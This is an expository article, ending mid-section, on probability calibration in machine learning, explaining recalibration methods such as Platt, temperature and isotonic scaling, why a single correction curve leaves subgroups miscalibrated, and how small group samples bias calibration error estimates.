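# Calibration within subgroups and under distribution shift

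## Calibration and the methods that repair it after training

Many models in statistics and machine learning assign a probability to each case, such as a 30% chance that a patient returns to hospital within a month. Calibration is the agreement between these probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. Of the patients given a 30% chance, about 30% should return. Weather forecasters were checking their forecasts this way a century ago, and the same check now applies to risk tools in courts and hospitals, image classifiers and language models. A model is fairly easy to calibrate across a whole population but much harder to calibrate within particular groups or keep calibrated on a new population, largely because of how the standard repair methods work.

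### Scores and observed rates

The probability that a model assigns to an outcome for one case is its score. Write f(X) for the score of a case with features X, and Y for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Overall calibration is the condition

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p

for every score p the model produces. In words, among all cases with score p, a fraction p have the outcome.

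Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts. *Classifier calibration*, a survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2023), recounts how the UK's Met Office used to explain this using rain forecasts. A dry day after an 80% forecast does not make the forecast wrong, but over a long run of such days it should rain on about 80% of them. The survey also reprints a table of 123 rain forecasts that Hallenbeck published in 1920. Rain followed 7 of the 31 forecasts between 20% and 29%, a rate of 23%, which is about right. It followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, a rate of 53%, so those forecasts were too low. Plotting the observed rate against the score gives the calibration curve, also known as a reliability diagram. The curve lies on the diagonal where calibration is perfect, above it where the scores are too low, and below it where they are too high.

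Calibration is different from accuracy. Suppose 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have a disease, and a model gives every patient a score of 10%. The model is perfectly calibrated, because 10% of the patients with that score are ill, but it is useless for deciding whom to examine first. A second model gives 500 patients a score of 2% and the other 500 a score of 18%, and 10 people in the first group and 90 in the second turn out to be ill. This model is also perfectly calibrated, and the half with the higher score contains 90% of the ill patients. The base rate, the share of a population that has the outcome, is 10% in this example. A model that gives everyone the same score is calibrated only if that score equals the base rate, as Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues note in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017).

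Conversely, a model that gave every ill patient 60% and every healthy one 50% would separate the two groups perfectly, but its scores would be meaningless as probabilities. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) contrasts the usefulness that accuracy supplies with the "trustworthiness" (rightly in quotation marks) that people look to calibration for.

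### When a score becomes a decision

If all anyone wants is a ranking, the probabilities hardly matter. They matter once somebody acts on every case above some threshold. Acting on a case with probability p risks a false alarm, at an average cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). Leaving it alone risks a miss, at an average cost of p × (cost of a miss). Acting is therefore the cheaper choice once p exceeds

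cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

Silva Filho and colleagues calculate that if a false alarm costs four times as much as a miss, the threshold for acting should be 4/5, or 0.8. This holds only if the scores match the true rates. Suppose cases with a score of 0.85 have a true rate of 0.6. Acting on them, as the threshold requires, costs an average of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 units, while leaving them alone would cost 0.6. One can search past data for a better threshold, but the search has to be repeated whenever the costs change. With calibrated scores, the formula gives the threshold directly.

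Wisconsin's public schools offer a case in between. Their Dropout Early Warning System predicts each pupil's chance of graduating on time, and officials then sort the pupils into high, medium and low risk. Derr and colleagues, drawing on an earlier study of the system by Perdomo and others, point out that pupils with a predicted chance p do not graduate at rate p. Still, the "high risk" pupils do graduate less often than the rest. Officials can therefore use the scores to pick out the pupils most in need of help, but not to work out how many of them would graduate without it.

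### Measuring the error

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the calibration curve to one number. Sort the cases into bins by score, find the gap in each bin between the observed rate and the average score, and average the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ over bins of (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |observed rate in bin − average score in bin|

Suppose 100 cases are split into two bins. The lower bin has 60 cases with an average score of 0.20, and 15 of them have the outcome, a rate of 0.25 and a gap of 0.05. The upper bin has 40 cases with an average score of 0.80, and 26 of them have the outcome, a rate of 0.65 and a gap of 0.15. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09. For classifiers that choose among many classes, the common version compares only the highest class score with how often that class is correct.

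ECE depends on the choice of bins and is unreliable in small samples. Even with unlimited data, it does not measure discrimination, so the clinic's constant score of 10% has an ECE of zero. Researchers therefore report ECE alongside two losses that depend on both calibration and discrimination. The Brier score is the average of (q − y)², where q is the score and y is the outcome, 0 or 1. Log loss is the average over all cases of −log q when the event happens and −log(1 − q) when it does not.

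Both are proper losses, meaning that a forecaster minimizes expected loss by reporting the true probability. If the true probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 gives 0.25, and reporting 1 gives 0.30. Log loss penalizes exaggeration much more heavily, and becomes infinite if an event given a probability of 0 happens even once.

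A proper loss is the sum of calibration loss, which comes from scores that differ from the observed rates, and refinement loss, which comes from giving the same score to cases that turn out differently. In the clinic, the constant score has a Brier score of 0.09 and the 2%-or-18% model has 0.0836. Both have zero calibration loss, so the whole difference is refinement loss. This is why *Probability calibration*, a guide to tools in the Python library scikit-learn, warns that a lower Brier score need not mean better calibration, since a worse-calibrated model could score lower by telling cases apart better.

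*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) relies on the known result that a recalibration map whose only input is the old score can increase refinement loss but cannot reduce it. So if applying such a map lowers the true expected Brier score, the improvement must come from better calibration.

### Why trained models need repair

The distortions depend on the type of model. Naive Bayes treats features as independent when they usually are not, which pushes its scores towards 0 and 1, as Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) describe in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*. Random forests give scores too close to the middle of the range because they average the outputs of many decision trees. A forest can reach a score of 0 only if every tree outputs 0, and a little noise in a few trees is enough to prevent that.

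Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found the neural networks of their day well calibrated. Twelve years later, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) showed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that this was no longer true, measuring an ECE of 16.5% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. In their explanation, a large network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower its log loss on them by raising its confidence, and it keeps doing so after this stops helping on new examples. They did not claim to have shown causation, and Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, cite theoretical work in which calibration does not simply worsen as networks grow.

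### Three correction maps

Post-hoc calibration, or recalibration, fits a map from a trained model's scores to new scores without changing the model. Fitting the map requires a calibration set of labelled cases that the model did not train on. A model performs better on its training cases than on new ones, so a map fitted to training cases would push scores closer to 0 and 1 than the model's performance on new cases justifies.

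Platt scaling is the oldest of the three maps in machine learning. Platt (1999) devised it for support vector machines, classifiers whose raw output is a distance from a dividing boundary and not a probability. The new score is

σ(a·s + b), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

where s is the raw output and a and b are two numbers to fit. The procedure is to run the model over the calibration set, note s and the outcome for each case, and choose the a and b that minimise log loss. This is logistic regression with a single input. The number a stretches or compresses the differences between cases, and b moves every score up or down.

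For a model that already produces probabilities, the natural choice of s is the logit, log(p / (1 − p)). A score of 0.9 has a logit of about 2.2. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.3, the score becomes σ(0.8), or about 0.69. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 leaves every score unchanged, so the method can leave a model alone if it needs no repair. No values of a and b do this when s is the probability itself, and Berta and colleagues found that this version made conventional models for tabular data worse on average.

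Temperature scaling has only one number to fit. A classifier with many classes produces a logit for each, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a number T before that step. With two classes it amounts to σ(logit / T), which is Platt scaling without the shift b. If T = 2, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, and a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75. Any T above 1 pulls scores towards an even split, and any T below 1 pushes them apart. The order of the classes never changes, so neither does the model's accuracy. (Users of language models know temperature as a dial for making text more or less random. The arithmetic is the same, but there people usually set T by hand and do not fit it to outcomes.)

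T is also chosen to minimise log loss on the calibration set. Mattei and Loureiro show that this problem is convex in 1/T and has a single best value as long as the model makes at least one mistake on the calibration set. If it makes none, the fit drives T towards zero and every score towards certainty. This can happen by luck on a small calibration set, and temperature scaling then makes overconfidence worse. They suggest requiring T to be at least 1 as a simple safeguard. With two classes, temperature scaling also cannot change a score of 0.5, even if cases with that score have the outcome only 30% of the time.

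Isotonic regression replaces the formula with a single assumption, that a higher old score should never get a lower new one. Among all maps that satisfy this assumption, it picks the one with the smallest squared error (Brier score) on the calibration set. The usual algorithm, pooling adjacent violators, sorts the calibration cases by score and starts with their outcomes as the fitted values. Wherever a value is higher than the one after it, the algorithm replaces both with their average, and it continues, averaging whole blocks where necessary, until the values never fall.

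Take four cases with scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and outcomes 0, 1, 0 and 1. The outcomes fall from 1 to 0 between the second and third cases, so the algorithm pools those two cases and assigns each their average, 0.5. The values are now 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which never fall as the score rises, so the algorithm stops.

In this example, a later case with a score of 0.2 would now get a score of exactly 0 because of one earlier case, and if it then had the outcome, the log loss would be infinite. The middle two cases are also now tied, so the model's ranking of them is lost. Isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves order, unlike the other two maps, but it needs enough data. According to scikit-learn, it does as well as Platt scaling or better once there are roughly 1,000 calibration cases.

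### How well the repairs work

Guo and colleagues fitted temperature scaling and isotonic regression to image and text classifiers and measured ECE on test data. Some of their results:

| Data and network | Before | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs, ResNet 110 | 16.53% | 1.26% | 4.99% |
| Bird species, ResNet 50 | 9.19% | 1.85% | 5.22% |
| ImageNet photographs, ResNet 152 | 5.48% | 1.86% | 4.77% |
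| Film reviews, two classes, TreeLSTM | 6.63% | 1.84% | 1.65% |
| Reuters news, DAN 3 | 0.85% | 0.91% | 1.15% |

Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, removed most of the calibration error in the image classifiers. Isotonic regression was at a disadvantage on those models because it handles only two classes at a time and had to be fitted once per class. On the two-class film reviews, it did slightly better than temperature scaling. The Reuters model had almost no calibration error to begin with, and both methods added some.

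No method clearly wins in later, larger comparisons. Berta and colleagues tested dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data and ranked them by improvement in Brier score. For two-class problems, Platt scaling on logits and two close variants with an extra parameter did best on average. Methods that produce steps, such as isotonic regression, did worse than smooth ones, and a variant of isotonic regression that draws sloping lines between the steps beat the standard form. Step-producing methods still scored well on ECE, which is a reason to distrust comparisons that report only ECE. Recalibration consistently helped image classifiers, but no method reliably improved on the original scores of conventional tabular models.

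*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a standard benchmark on telephone customers who cancel their contracts, found the opposite. Isotonic regression was the best choice for four of five models, and temperature scaling failed. The models were mostly ensembles of decision trees trained with extra weight on the rarer outcome, which left their scores bunched at two ends. Such weighting tends to inflate the scores for the rarer outcome, and correcting this requires shifting the scores, which temperature scaling cannot do. Platt scaling halved the ECE of the worst-calibrated models but slightly worsened one that was already well calibrated. A single dataset is weak evidence against 2,000 experiments about which method to try first, but the audit does show that the right calibration map depends on the shape of the distortion.

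Even a map that fits well matches scores to outcomes only on average across everyone with a given score. All three maps take the score as their only input, so two people with the same original score get the same new one, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Overall calibration therefore does not guarantee group calibration, which is the same match within a named group.

The match also holds only for the population that the calibration set came from. Guo and colleagues assume that training, calibration and test data share one distribution. Silva Filho and colleagues limit their survey to classifiers used in the setting where they were calibrated, though they allow for changes in the base rate or the costs of error. If one hospital fits a calibration map on its own patients and another hospital adopts the recalibrated model, the fitting doesn't ensure that a score of 30% still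 means a 30% chance at the second hospital.

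## Why one correction curve fails for particular groups

Suppose a hospital recalibrates its readmission model on last year's patients, and about 30% of all patients with a score of 30% are readmitted. A doctor treating an 85-year-old still cannot assume that the figure holds for patients over 80, and recalibration may even have made the scores for that group worse. More data or a better correction curve would not have helped much, because a single curve averages over different kinds of patients.

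### What group calibration requires

Write A for the group a person belongs to. A model has group calibration if

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p, A = a) = p

for every group a and every score p that its members receive. This is the definition in *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. It adds only the condition A = a to the definition of overall calibration. No real model meets it exactly, so Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, allow a tolerance: among the group's members with score p, the average chance of the outcome must lie within some small α of p.

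If every person belongs to exactly one of the groups, group calibration guarantees overall calibration, because an average of rates that all equal p is also p. Overall calibration does not guarantee group calibration, however. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives an example in which a model assigns a 60% chance of cancer to a set of people, and 60% of them have it. But it could be that everybody in one half of the set has cancer and only 20% of the other half do.

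Checking a predicted probability requires grouping cases, because each patient's outcome can be observed only once. Overall calibration groups them by score, which is only one way to do it. Höltgen and Williamson (2023) suggest in *On the Richness of Calibration* that grouping by score became standard partly by accident, because the early work was on weather forecasts and the people evaluating them had the forecasts and outcomes but not the information behind the forecasts.

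Group calibration requires that people with equal scores have the outcome at equal rates, whichever group they are in. The groups can still have different base rates and different average scores. According to *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), writers on algorithmic fairness have counted a failure of group calibration against a model, because scores that are calibrated for one group but not for another suggest that the model fits one of them better.

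### How averaging moves the error

Suppose a model gives 1,000 loan applicants the same raw score, a 0.22 chance of default. Group A has 900 of them, and 32% default. Group B has the other 100, and 22% default. The raw score is right for B and 0.10 too low for A.

In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) write any post-hoc map as g(S), where S is the old score. All 1,000 applicants have the same S, so any g gives them all the same new score.

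The best value for that shared score is the pooled outcome rate. Let r_A(s) be the outcome rate among members of A with score s, and w_A(s) the share of A among everyone with score s, and likewise for B. The pooled rate is

r(s) = w_A(s) × r_A(s) + w_B(s) × r_B(s).

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that, under any proper loss, no function of the score has a lower expected loss than the one that maps each score to the outcome rate among people with that score. For the applicants, this rate is 0.9 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.31, where the weights are the groups' shares at that score. These may be very different from their shares in the population. A group that is small overall can be the majority among people with high scores, and there it would pull the correction curve towards its own rate.

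Subtracting each group's rate from the pooled rate gives the errors that remain after a perfect recalibration:

error for A = −w_B(s) × (r_A(s) − r_B(s))

error for B = w_A(s) × (r_A(s) − r_B(s))

Each group's error is the gap between the two rates multiplied by the *other* group's share. The gap here is 0.10, so A's error is 0.01 (a tenth of the gap) and B's is 0.09 (nine tenths).

| | True rate | Raw score | Error before | New score | Error after |
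|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (900) | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.10 too low | 0.31 | 0.01 too low |
| Group B (100) | 0.22 | 0.22 | none | 0.31 | 0.09 too high |
| Everyone | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.09 too low | 0.31 | none |

The new scores predict 279 defaults in A, where 288 occur, and 31 in B, where 22 occur. They predict nine too few in A and nine too many in B, so the overall error is zero. But A has 900 people and B has only 100, so the scores are too low by an average of 1 percentage point in A and too high by an average of 9 in B.

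A second round of recalibration would not help. A strictly increasing map never gives two different scores the same new value, so the same people share a score before and after. Their outcomes are also unchanged, so the rates are still 0.32 and 0.22, and the gap is still 0.10. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove more generally that no invertible map changes what they call grouping loss, the part of a proper loss that arises because people with equal scores have different chances of the outcome.

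Isotonic regression is a partial exception because its flat steps merge neighbouring scores, which can close a gap between two groups by luck. For instance, giving everyone the base rate would calibrate any two groups that happen to have the same base rate. But merging scores discards information.

Another option is to give up overall calibration and use a compromise score. A score of 0.27 would be 0.05 too low for A and 0.05 too high for B, and no single score can reduce the larger error below 0.05, which is half the gap between the two groups' rates. Recalibrating to the pooled rate does much worse by this measure, since it only reduces the larger error from 0.10 to 0.09 and moves it from A to B. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) reports a similar result in a credit approval experiment, where recalibration after training had little effect on calibration in the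 worst subgroup.

### Why the usual measures miss it

ECE is zero for the recalibrated applicants, so it gives no warning. The Brier score does register the problem, but only faintly. Refinement loss, the part of a proper loss that recalibration cannot reduce, itself has two parts: the grouping loss and the uncertainty that would remain even if the model used all its information. For the Brier score, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado write the full sum as

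E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)],

where C is the pooled rate at the person's score and Q is the person's chance given all the features. Assume that everyone in A has a chance of 0.32 and everyone in B a chance of 0.22. Before recalibration the three terms are 0.0081, 0.0009 and 0.2130, for a total of 0.2220. Recalibration removes the 0.0081 and leaves 0.2139. The grouping loss of 0.0009 is less than half a percent of what is left, yet it contains the whole of B's nine-point error. Anyone comparing models by Brier score would see a clear improvement and no sign of trouble.

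### What a threshold does to the smaller group

Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose chance of default exceeds 0.25. It approves all 1,000 applicants if it uses the raw scores, which is a mistake for A, and refuses them all if it uses the recalibrated scores, which is a mistake for B. B's default rate is 22%, which is below the lender's limit, and 78 of its 100 members would have repaid.

The lender still gains overall from recalibration. A threshold of 0.25 is right when lending to a defaulter costs three times as much as refusing a good borrower. If refusing a good borrower costs one unit, refusing a member of A costs 0.68 units on average and lending to them costs 0.96, so the new scores save 0.28 units on each of 900 people, a total of 252. Refusing a member of B costs 0.78 units on average and lending to them costs 0.66, so the new scores lose 0.12 units on each of 100 people, a total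 of 12. A lender choosing only between the raw and recalibrated scores should therefore choose the recalibrated ones. Applicants in B would have reason to object, because their raw scores were already correct.

### When one map is enough

The argument requires the groups to have different rates at the same score. If their rates are equal at every score, *Classification* proves that a single map calibrates every group by sending each score to their shared rate.

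The chapter's credit data come close to this. The Federal Reserve published figures from 2003 on the TransUnion credit scores of 174,047 people and whether they later fell seriously behind on a debt. The distribution of scores differs strongly between racial groups. But the outcome rates at each score are fairly similar across groups, so a single increasing map would turn the scores into probabilities that are roughly calibrated for each group. Large differences in scores or base rates are therefore not evidence that one map will fail.

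### Why the groups' curves differ

The simplest cause is that the model lacks relevant information. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, and a risk tool that leaves out sex gives both the same score. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) plots reoffending in Broward County, Florida, against scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants from 1 to 10. Among defendants with a score of 7, more than 60% of the men reoffended, compared with fewer than half of the women. Across the range of scores, women reoffended about as often as men who scored two points lower.

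Other tools show the same pattern. Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp (2016) studied the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which also omits sex, in 14,310 US federal offenders. Women in the "moderate" band had a 37% chance of reoffending, compared with 52% for men in the same band, according to a summary of their results in Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment*. *Comparing meters to yards*, which draws on data from 241,596 young people in ten US states, concludes that "gender-neutral" tools are likely to place girls in too high a risk category.

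With the federal instrument, the failure is specific to sex. In a separate sample of more than 34,000 offenders, a given score corresponded to roughly the same probability of rearrest for Black and white offenders, even though Black offenders had modestly higher scores on average. A single correction curve would therefore have worked tolerably well for those two racial groups but badly for men and women. Whether a model needs more than one curve depends on which groups are being compared.

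A feature can also be available for everybody but predict less well in one group, which Corbett-Davies and Goel discuss as a problem of subgroup validity. If police record arrests differently for different racial groups, past arrests may not be equally informative about each group. (Faulty records of the outcome are a separate problem.) The resulting error looks different from the one in the COMPAS data. Suppose that in group A, 40% of people with a late payment on file default, compared with 10% of those without one, while in group B the rates are 30% and 20%. A model fitted to a 90:10 mix of the groups, with late payments as its only feature, would give scores of 0.39 and 0.11. For B, the high score is 0.09 too high and the low score 0.09 too low. If half of B's members have a late payment, these errors cancel and B's average score matches its default rate of 25%, so checking the average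 would not reveal them.

The remaining cause is scarce training data. Training minimizes the loss over all cases, so if a group makes up a tenth of the data, mistakes about it carry a tenth of the weight. The model also has fewer examples from which to learn patterns specific to that group. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention commercial image programs that had difficulty classifying the gender of people with dark skin, possibly because the standard datasets contained few such faces. This is a failure of accuracy rather than calibration, but the same shortage can distort scores.

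Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a mortgage lender's algorithm learns mainly about customers outside a poor community, where there is more money to be made, and gives everyone inside it the same low chance of repaying. If that figure equals the community's average repayment rate, the scores are calibrated for the community as a whole but far too low for its creditworthy members, a group that nobody is likely to have listed.

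In all of these cases, a better model would narrow the gap by using the missing feature, learning different patterns for different groups, or training on more examples from the neglected group. As Charpentier and Fernandes Machado note, reducing the grouping loss requires changing the score itself.

### A low average error that hides a pattern by age

Kelly and Smyth (2022) show the effect in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, using a model that most people would consider well calibrated. They trained a neural network on 49,000 patient records to predict cardiovascular disease, applied Platt scaling, and tested the result on another 15,000 records. The ECE was 0.74%, and the calibration curve lay almost on the diagonal.

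They then looked at the same predictions by age. Their measure compares, at each age v, the share of predictions that were correct with the model's average confidence:

error at age v = |accuracy at v − average confidence at v|.

At age 45, for example, about 79% of predictions were correct and the average confidence was 76%, an error of 3 points. The model was underconfident by more than 5 points for younger patients and overconfident for older ones. The average error over all ages, which Kelly and Smyth call the variable-based calibration error, was 2.04%, nearly three times the ECE.

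"Confidence" here is the probability of whichever label the model predicted, ill or healthy, so underconfidence about a young patient predicted to be healthy means that the model put the risk of disease too high, not too low. The measure also compares averages at each age without separating the scores. A large value shows that the confidence scores are not calibrated by age, but a value of zero would not show that they are, as the late-payment example shows.

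An average error of two points may be tolerable, but the error can in principle be much larger. Kelly and Smyth prove that a two-class model can have an ECE of zero and a variable-based error of 25 points. Suppose a model is always 75% confident, and is right every time for the younger half of patients and half the time for the older half. It is right 75% of the time overall, so its ECE is zero, but its confidence is 25 points too low for the younger half and 25 points too high for the older half.

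Perez-Lebel and colleagues looked for such hidden differences without naming groups in advance. They sorted images by an image classifier's confidence and used a decision tree to split the images at each confidence level into regions with different accuracy. On ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects, they fitted isotonic regression on half the images and tested on the rest. For the ConvNeXt Tiny network, recalibration cut the calibration loss from 0.017 to 0.000, but the estimated grouping loss was 0.036 before and 0.039 after. The network remained strongly overconfident on one part of the images and underconfident on the other, as expected from the pooling argument.

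None of the 15 networks showed substantial grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the kind they had been trained on. The method gives only a lower bound, so some grouping loss may have gone undetected. Still, although one map cannot close a gap between groups, a given model may not have a gap large enough to matter.

### Fitting a separate map for each group

The obvious remedy is to give the map a second input. *KAISEN* (2026), a procedure for auditing clinical risk models, does this with a version of Platt scaling in which each group a has its own two numbers:

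new score = σ(α_a × logit(old score) + β_a).

For the loan applicants, using α = 1 for both groups, with β = 0 for B and β ≈ 0.51 for A, would leave B at 0.22 and move A to 0.32, removing both errors. The order of people within each group stays the same, but the order between groups can change, as it should. For example, a member of A with a raw score of 0.20 moves to about 0.29 and now ranks above a member of B at 0.25.

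Kelly and Smyth tested a remedy of this kind on four datasets. They used a decision tree to divide the calibration set into ranges of one variable, such as age, and fitted a separate map in each range. The table shows the results alongside those of the single map with the lowest ECE.

| Data and variable | ECE, one map | ECE, separate maps | Error by variable, one map | Error by variable, separate maps |
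|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes, by age | 1.65% | 1.64% | 9.59% | 2.11% |
| Bank marketing, by age | 2.38% | 2.10% | 2.83% | 0.52% |
| Yelp reviews, by length | 1.73% | 1.70% | 0.37% | 0.23% |
| Photographs, by human reaction time | 0.80% | 1.18% | 1.12% | 0.86% |

The census model, which predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, is the clearest example of both the problem and the fix. Before recalibration it was overconfident at every age, with an error of 20.67% by either measure. A single map reduced the ECE to 1.65% but left the model overconfident about people aged 35 to 65 and underconfident about everyone else. Separate maps removed most of this age-related error without raising the ECE. On the Yelp reviews, the single map left little error to correct. On the photographs, separate maps made the overall calibration somewhat worse.

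So separate maps do work under demanding conditions: the groups are few, do not overlap, and each have plenty of labelled cases, and the model's user knows each person's group and is allowed to act on it.

People belong to many groups at once. If a hospital has one map for women and another for the under-50s, a woman of 40 has two recalibrated scores and no rule for choosing between them. Correcting for one attribute at a time can also leave combinations of attributes miscalibrated. Suppose everyone has a score of 0.30, and the true rates are 0.20 for young women and older men and 0.40 for young men and older women, with equal numbers in all four groups. The score matches the true rate for women, men, the young and the old, so separate maps by sex or by age would change nothing, yet it is off by 0.10 in each of the four groups. Kelly and Smyth adjusted for one variable at a time and say that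 miscalibration across intersections of variables still needs a more thorough investigation. Multicalibration is an attempt to handle overlapping groups together.

Fitting a separate correction curve for every combination of groups would leave too little data for each curve. Two sexes, five age bands, six ethnic groups and four regions make 240 combinations, so a calibration set of 10,000 people would have an average of about 42 in each, spread over the whole range of scores. *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (2023) gives this as the reason calibration for all possible subgroups is hard to achieve or even verify, and why much of the research has settled for a small set of groups chosen in advance.

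The loan example suggests roughly when a separate map stops being worthwhile. With 100 members of B at a score of 0.22, their observed default rate would typically miss the true rate by about 0.04, which is clearly better than the pooled map's error of 0.09. With about 20 members, it would typically miss by 0.09 as well, so a separate map would only replace a predictable error with a random one of the same size. Platt scaling reduces this problem by fitting its two parameters to cases at all scores, but it assumes a shape for the curve. To guard against small samples, Kelly and Smyth required each age range to hold at least a tenth of the calibration set, so a smaller group would have to share its map with others. Höltgen and Williamson describe the general trade-off that smaller groups are more informative but give less robust estimates.

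Correction curves fitted to separate groups can't be applied if nobody knows which group a person belongs to. Many organizations do not record ethnicity or disability, and people may decline to state them. Luo and colleagues proposed a method for this situation, which appliedAI's *Local calibration* (2022) summarizes. It corrects each score using calibration cases with similar confidence, and gives more weight to those that resemble the case being corrected, according to a neural network's internal features. The method reduced the largest calibration errors within groups without using group labels, but it made overall calibration somewhat worse. It can only reduce these errors where members of a group resemble each other in the features. If the data contain no information about group membership, no method can distinguish the groups, and *Classification* notes that group calibration then generally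 fails.

The law may also prevent the use of a separate correction curve for each group. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids creditors to discriminate on the basis of race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. A lender with one curve for men and another for women would give two applicants with identical files different scores because of their sex, and would at the very least risk a lawsuit. Public bodies also face constitutional limits. Corbett-Davies and Goel wrote in 2018 that courts treat government decisions based explicitly on race or sex as suspect and examine them with special care.

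Courts do not always strike down separate risk tools for men and women. Wisconsin uses them, and in *State v. Loomis* (2016) its Supreme Court approved the practice, reasoning that it makes assessments more accurate, which benefits both defendants and the courts. Loomis had argued only that using sex violated his right to due process, so the court did not rule on whether it violates the guarantee of equal protection.

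## Measuring calibration in small groups

Before a hospital fits a separate correction curve for patients over 80, it needs to know how far off the current scores are for that group. If only 50 of those patients have a score near 30%, the hospital cannot tell whether those scores are accurate or several points off.

### How much error chance produces

If everyone in a group has a score of 0.3 and the true rate is exactly 0.3, the scores are perfectly calibrated. The observed rate among n people still varies around 0.3, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ n). This is about 0.065 for 50 people and 0.0065 for 5,000, so having a hundred times as many people reduces the standard error only tenfold.

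Measures of calibration error also ignore the sign of the gap. Observed rates of 0.25 and 0.35 average out to the right answer, but each counts as an error of 0.05. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this "folding". When the true error is zero, the average apparent error is

σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ,

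where σ is the standard error. That is about 0.05 for the 50 people and 0.005 for the 5,000. An auditor who compared the two groups would typically find the smaller one ten times worse calibrated, although both are perfect.

The bias shrinks as the true error grows, because the estimates then rarely have the wrong sign. It is therefore largest for scores that are close to calibrated, as recalibrated scores should be.

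Sadatsafavi and colleagues show this with the records of 40,830 heart attack patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days. They fitted one model to 8,830 patients and another to 500, then tested both on samples of different sizes. The table gives the average distance between the calibration curve and the diagonal, in percentage points.

| People in the test sample | Model fitted to 8,830 | Model fitted to 500 |
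|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.30 | 1.94 |
| 2,000 | 0.71 | 1.70 |
| 8,000 | 0.48 | 1.64 |
| 32,000 | 0.44 | 1.59 |

The better model's apparent threefold improvement comes entirely from the change in test sample size. With 500 test patients, even a perfectly calibrated model would have had a measured error of about 1.20 points, so nearly all of the 1.30 points measured for this model is noise.

Differences in sample size have already distorted comparisons between groups. In *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*, Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions, with about 20 times as many light-skinned as dark-skinned cases. Several measures showed better calibration for light-skinned patients, but the difference disappeared when the researchers cut the light-skinned test sample to the size of the dark-skinned one. The classifier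 may still be better calibrated for one group than the other, because a real difference could easily go undetected with so few dark-skinned cases.

Picking the worst of many groups inflates the error further. With 20 separate groups of 50 people, all perfectly calibrated at 0.3, the largest apparent error would typically be about 0.14. With 1,000 such groups it would be about 0.22.

Statistical corrections help somewhat. The correction that Sadatsafavi and colleagues found best overall shrinks all the observed errors by a common factor, chosen so that adding noise to the shrunken errors would, on average, reproduce the original result. It cuts the 1.30 points to 0.67. In one set of simulations with miscalibrated models, it removed 72% of the average bias but reduced the typical error of a single estimate by only 2%. The correction makes comparisons between groups of different sizes fairer,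 but it adds no information about a group of 50 people.

Ordinary bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. According to *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022), the confidence intervals it produces for the gap between groups can miss the true gap far more often than they should, because the estimate of the gap is biased.

### Comparing the measures

Calibration-in-the-large is the difference between a group's average score and its average outcome. It pools everyone in the group, so it is a sensible first check when data are scarce, but errors in opposite directions cancel. In the earlier late-payment example, group B's scores were 0.09 too high for one half of the group and 0.09 too low for the other, so the difference is zero.

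Binned ECE keeps the two halves apart and gives the correct average error of 0.09, but the result depends on the bins. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) explains that fewer bins reduce noise but increase bias, while more bins leave few cases in each. For 50 people with perfectly calibrated scores near 0.3, using five bins of ten instead of one raises the typical ECE from 0.05 to about 0.11. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports that 15 bins of equal width are the usual choice, but finds that bins with equal numbers of cases give less biased estimates.

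Smoothed ECE replaces the bins with a continuous curve. It estimates the rate at each score from people with similar scores, weighting the closest most heavily. The analyst still has to choose how wide a range of scores counts as similar. A wide range would average away the errors in group B, while a narrow one would make the estimate noisy. In *MCGRAD*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) object that smoothing just replaces one arbitrary choice with another.

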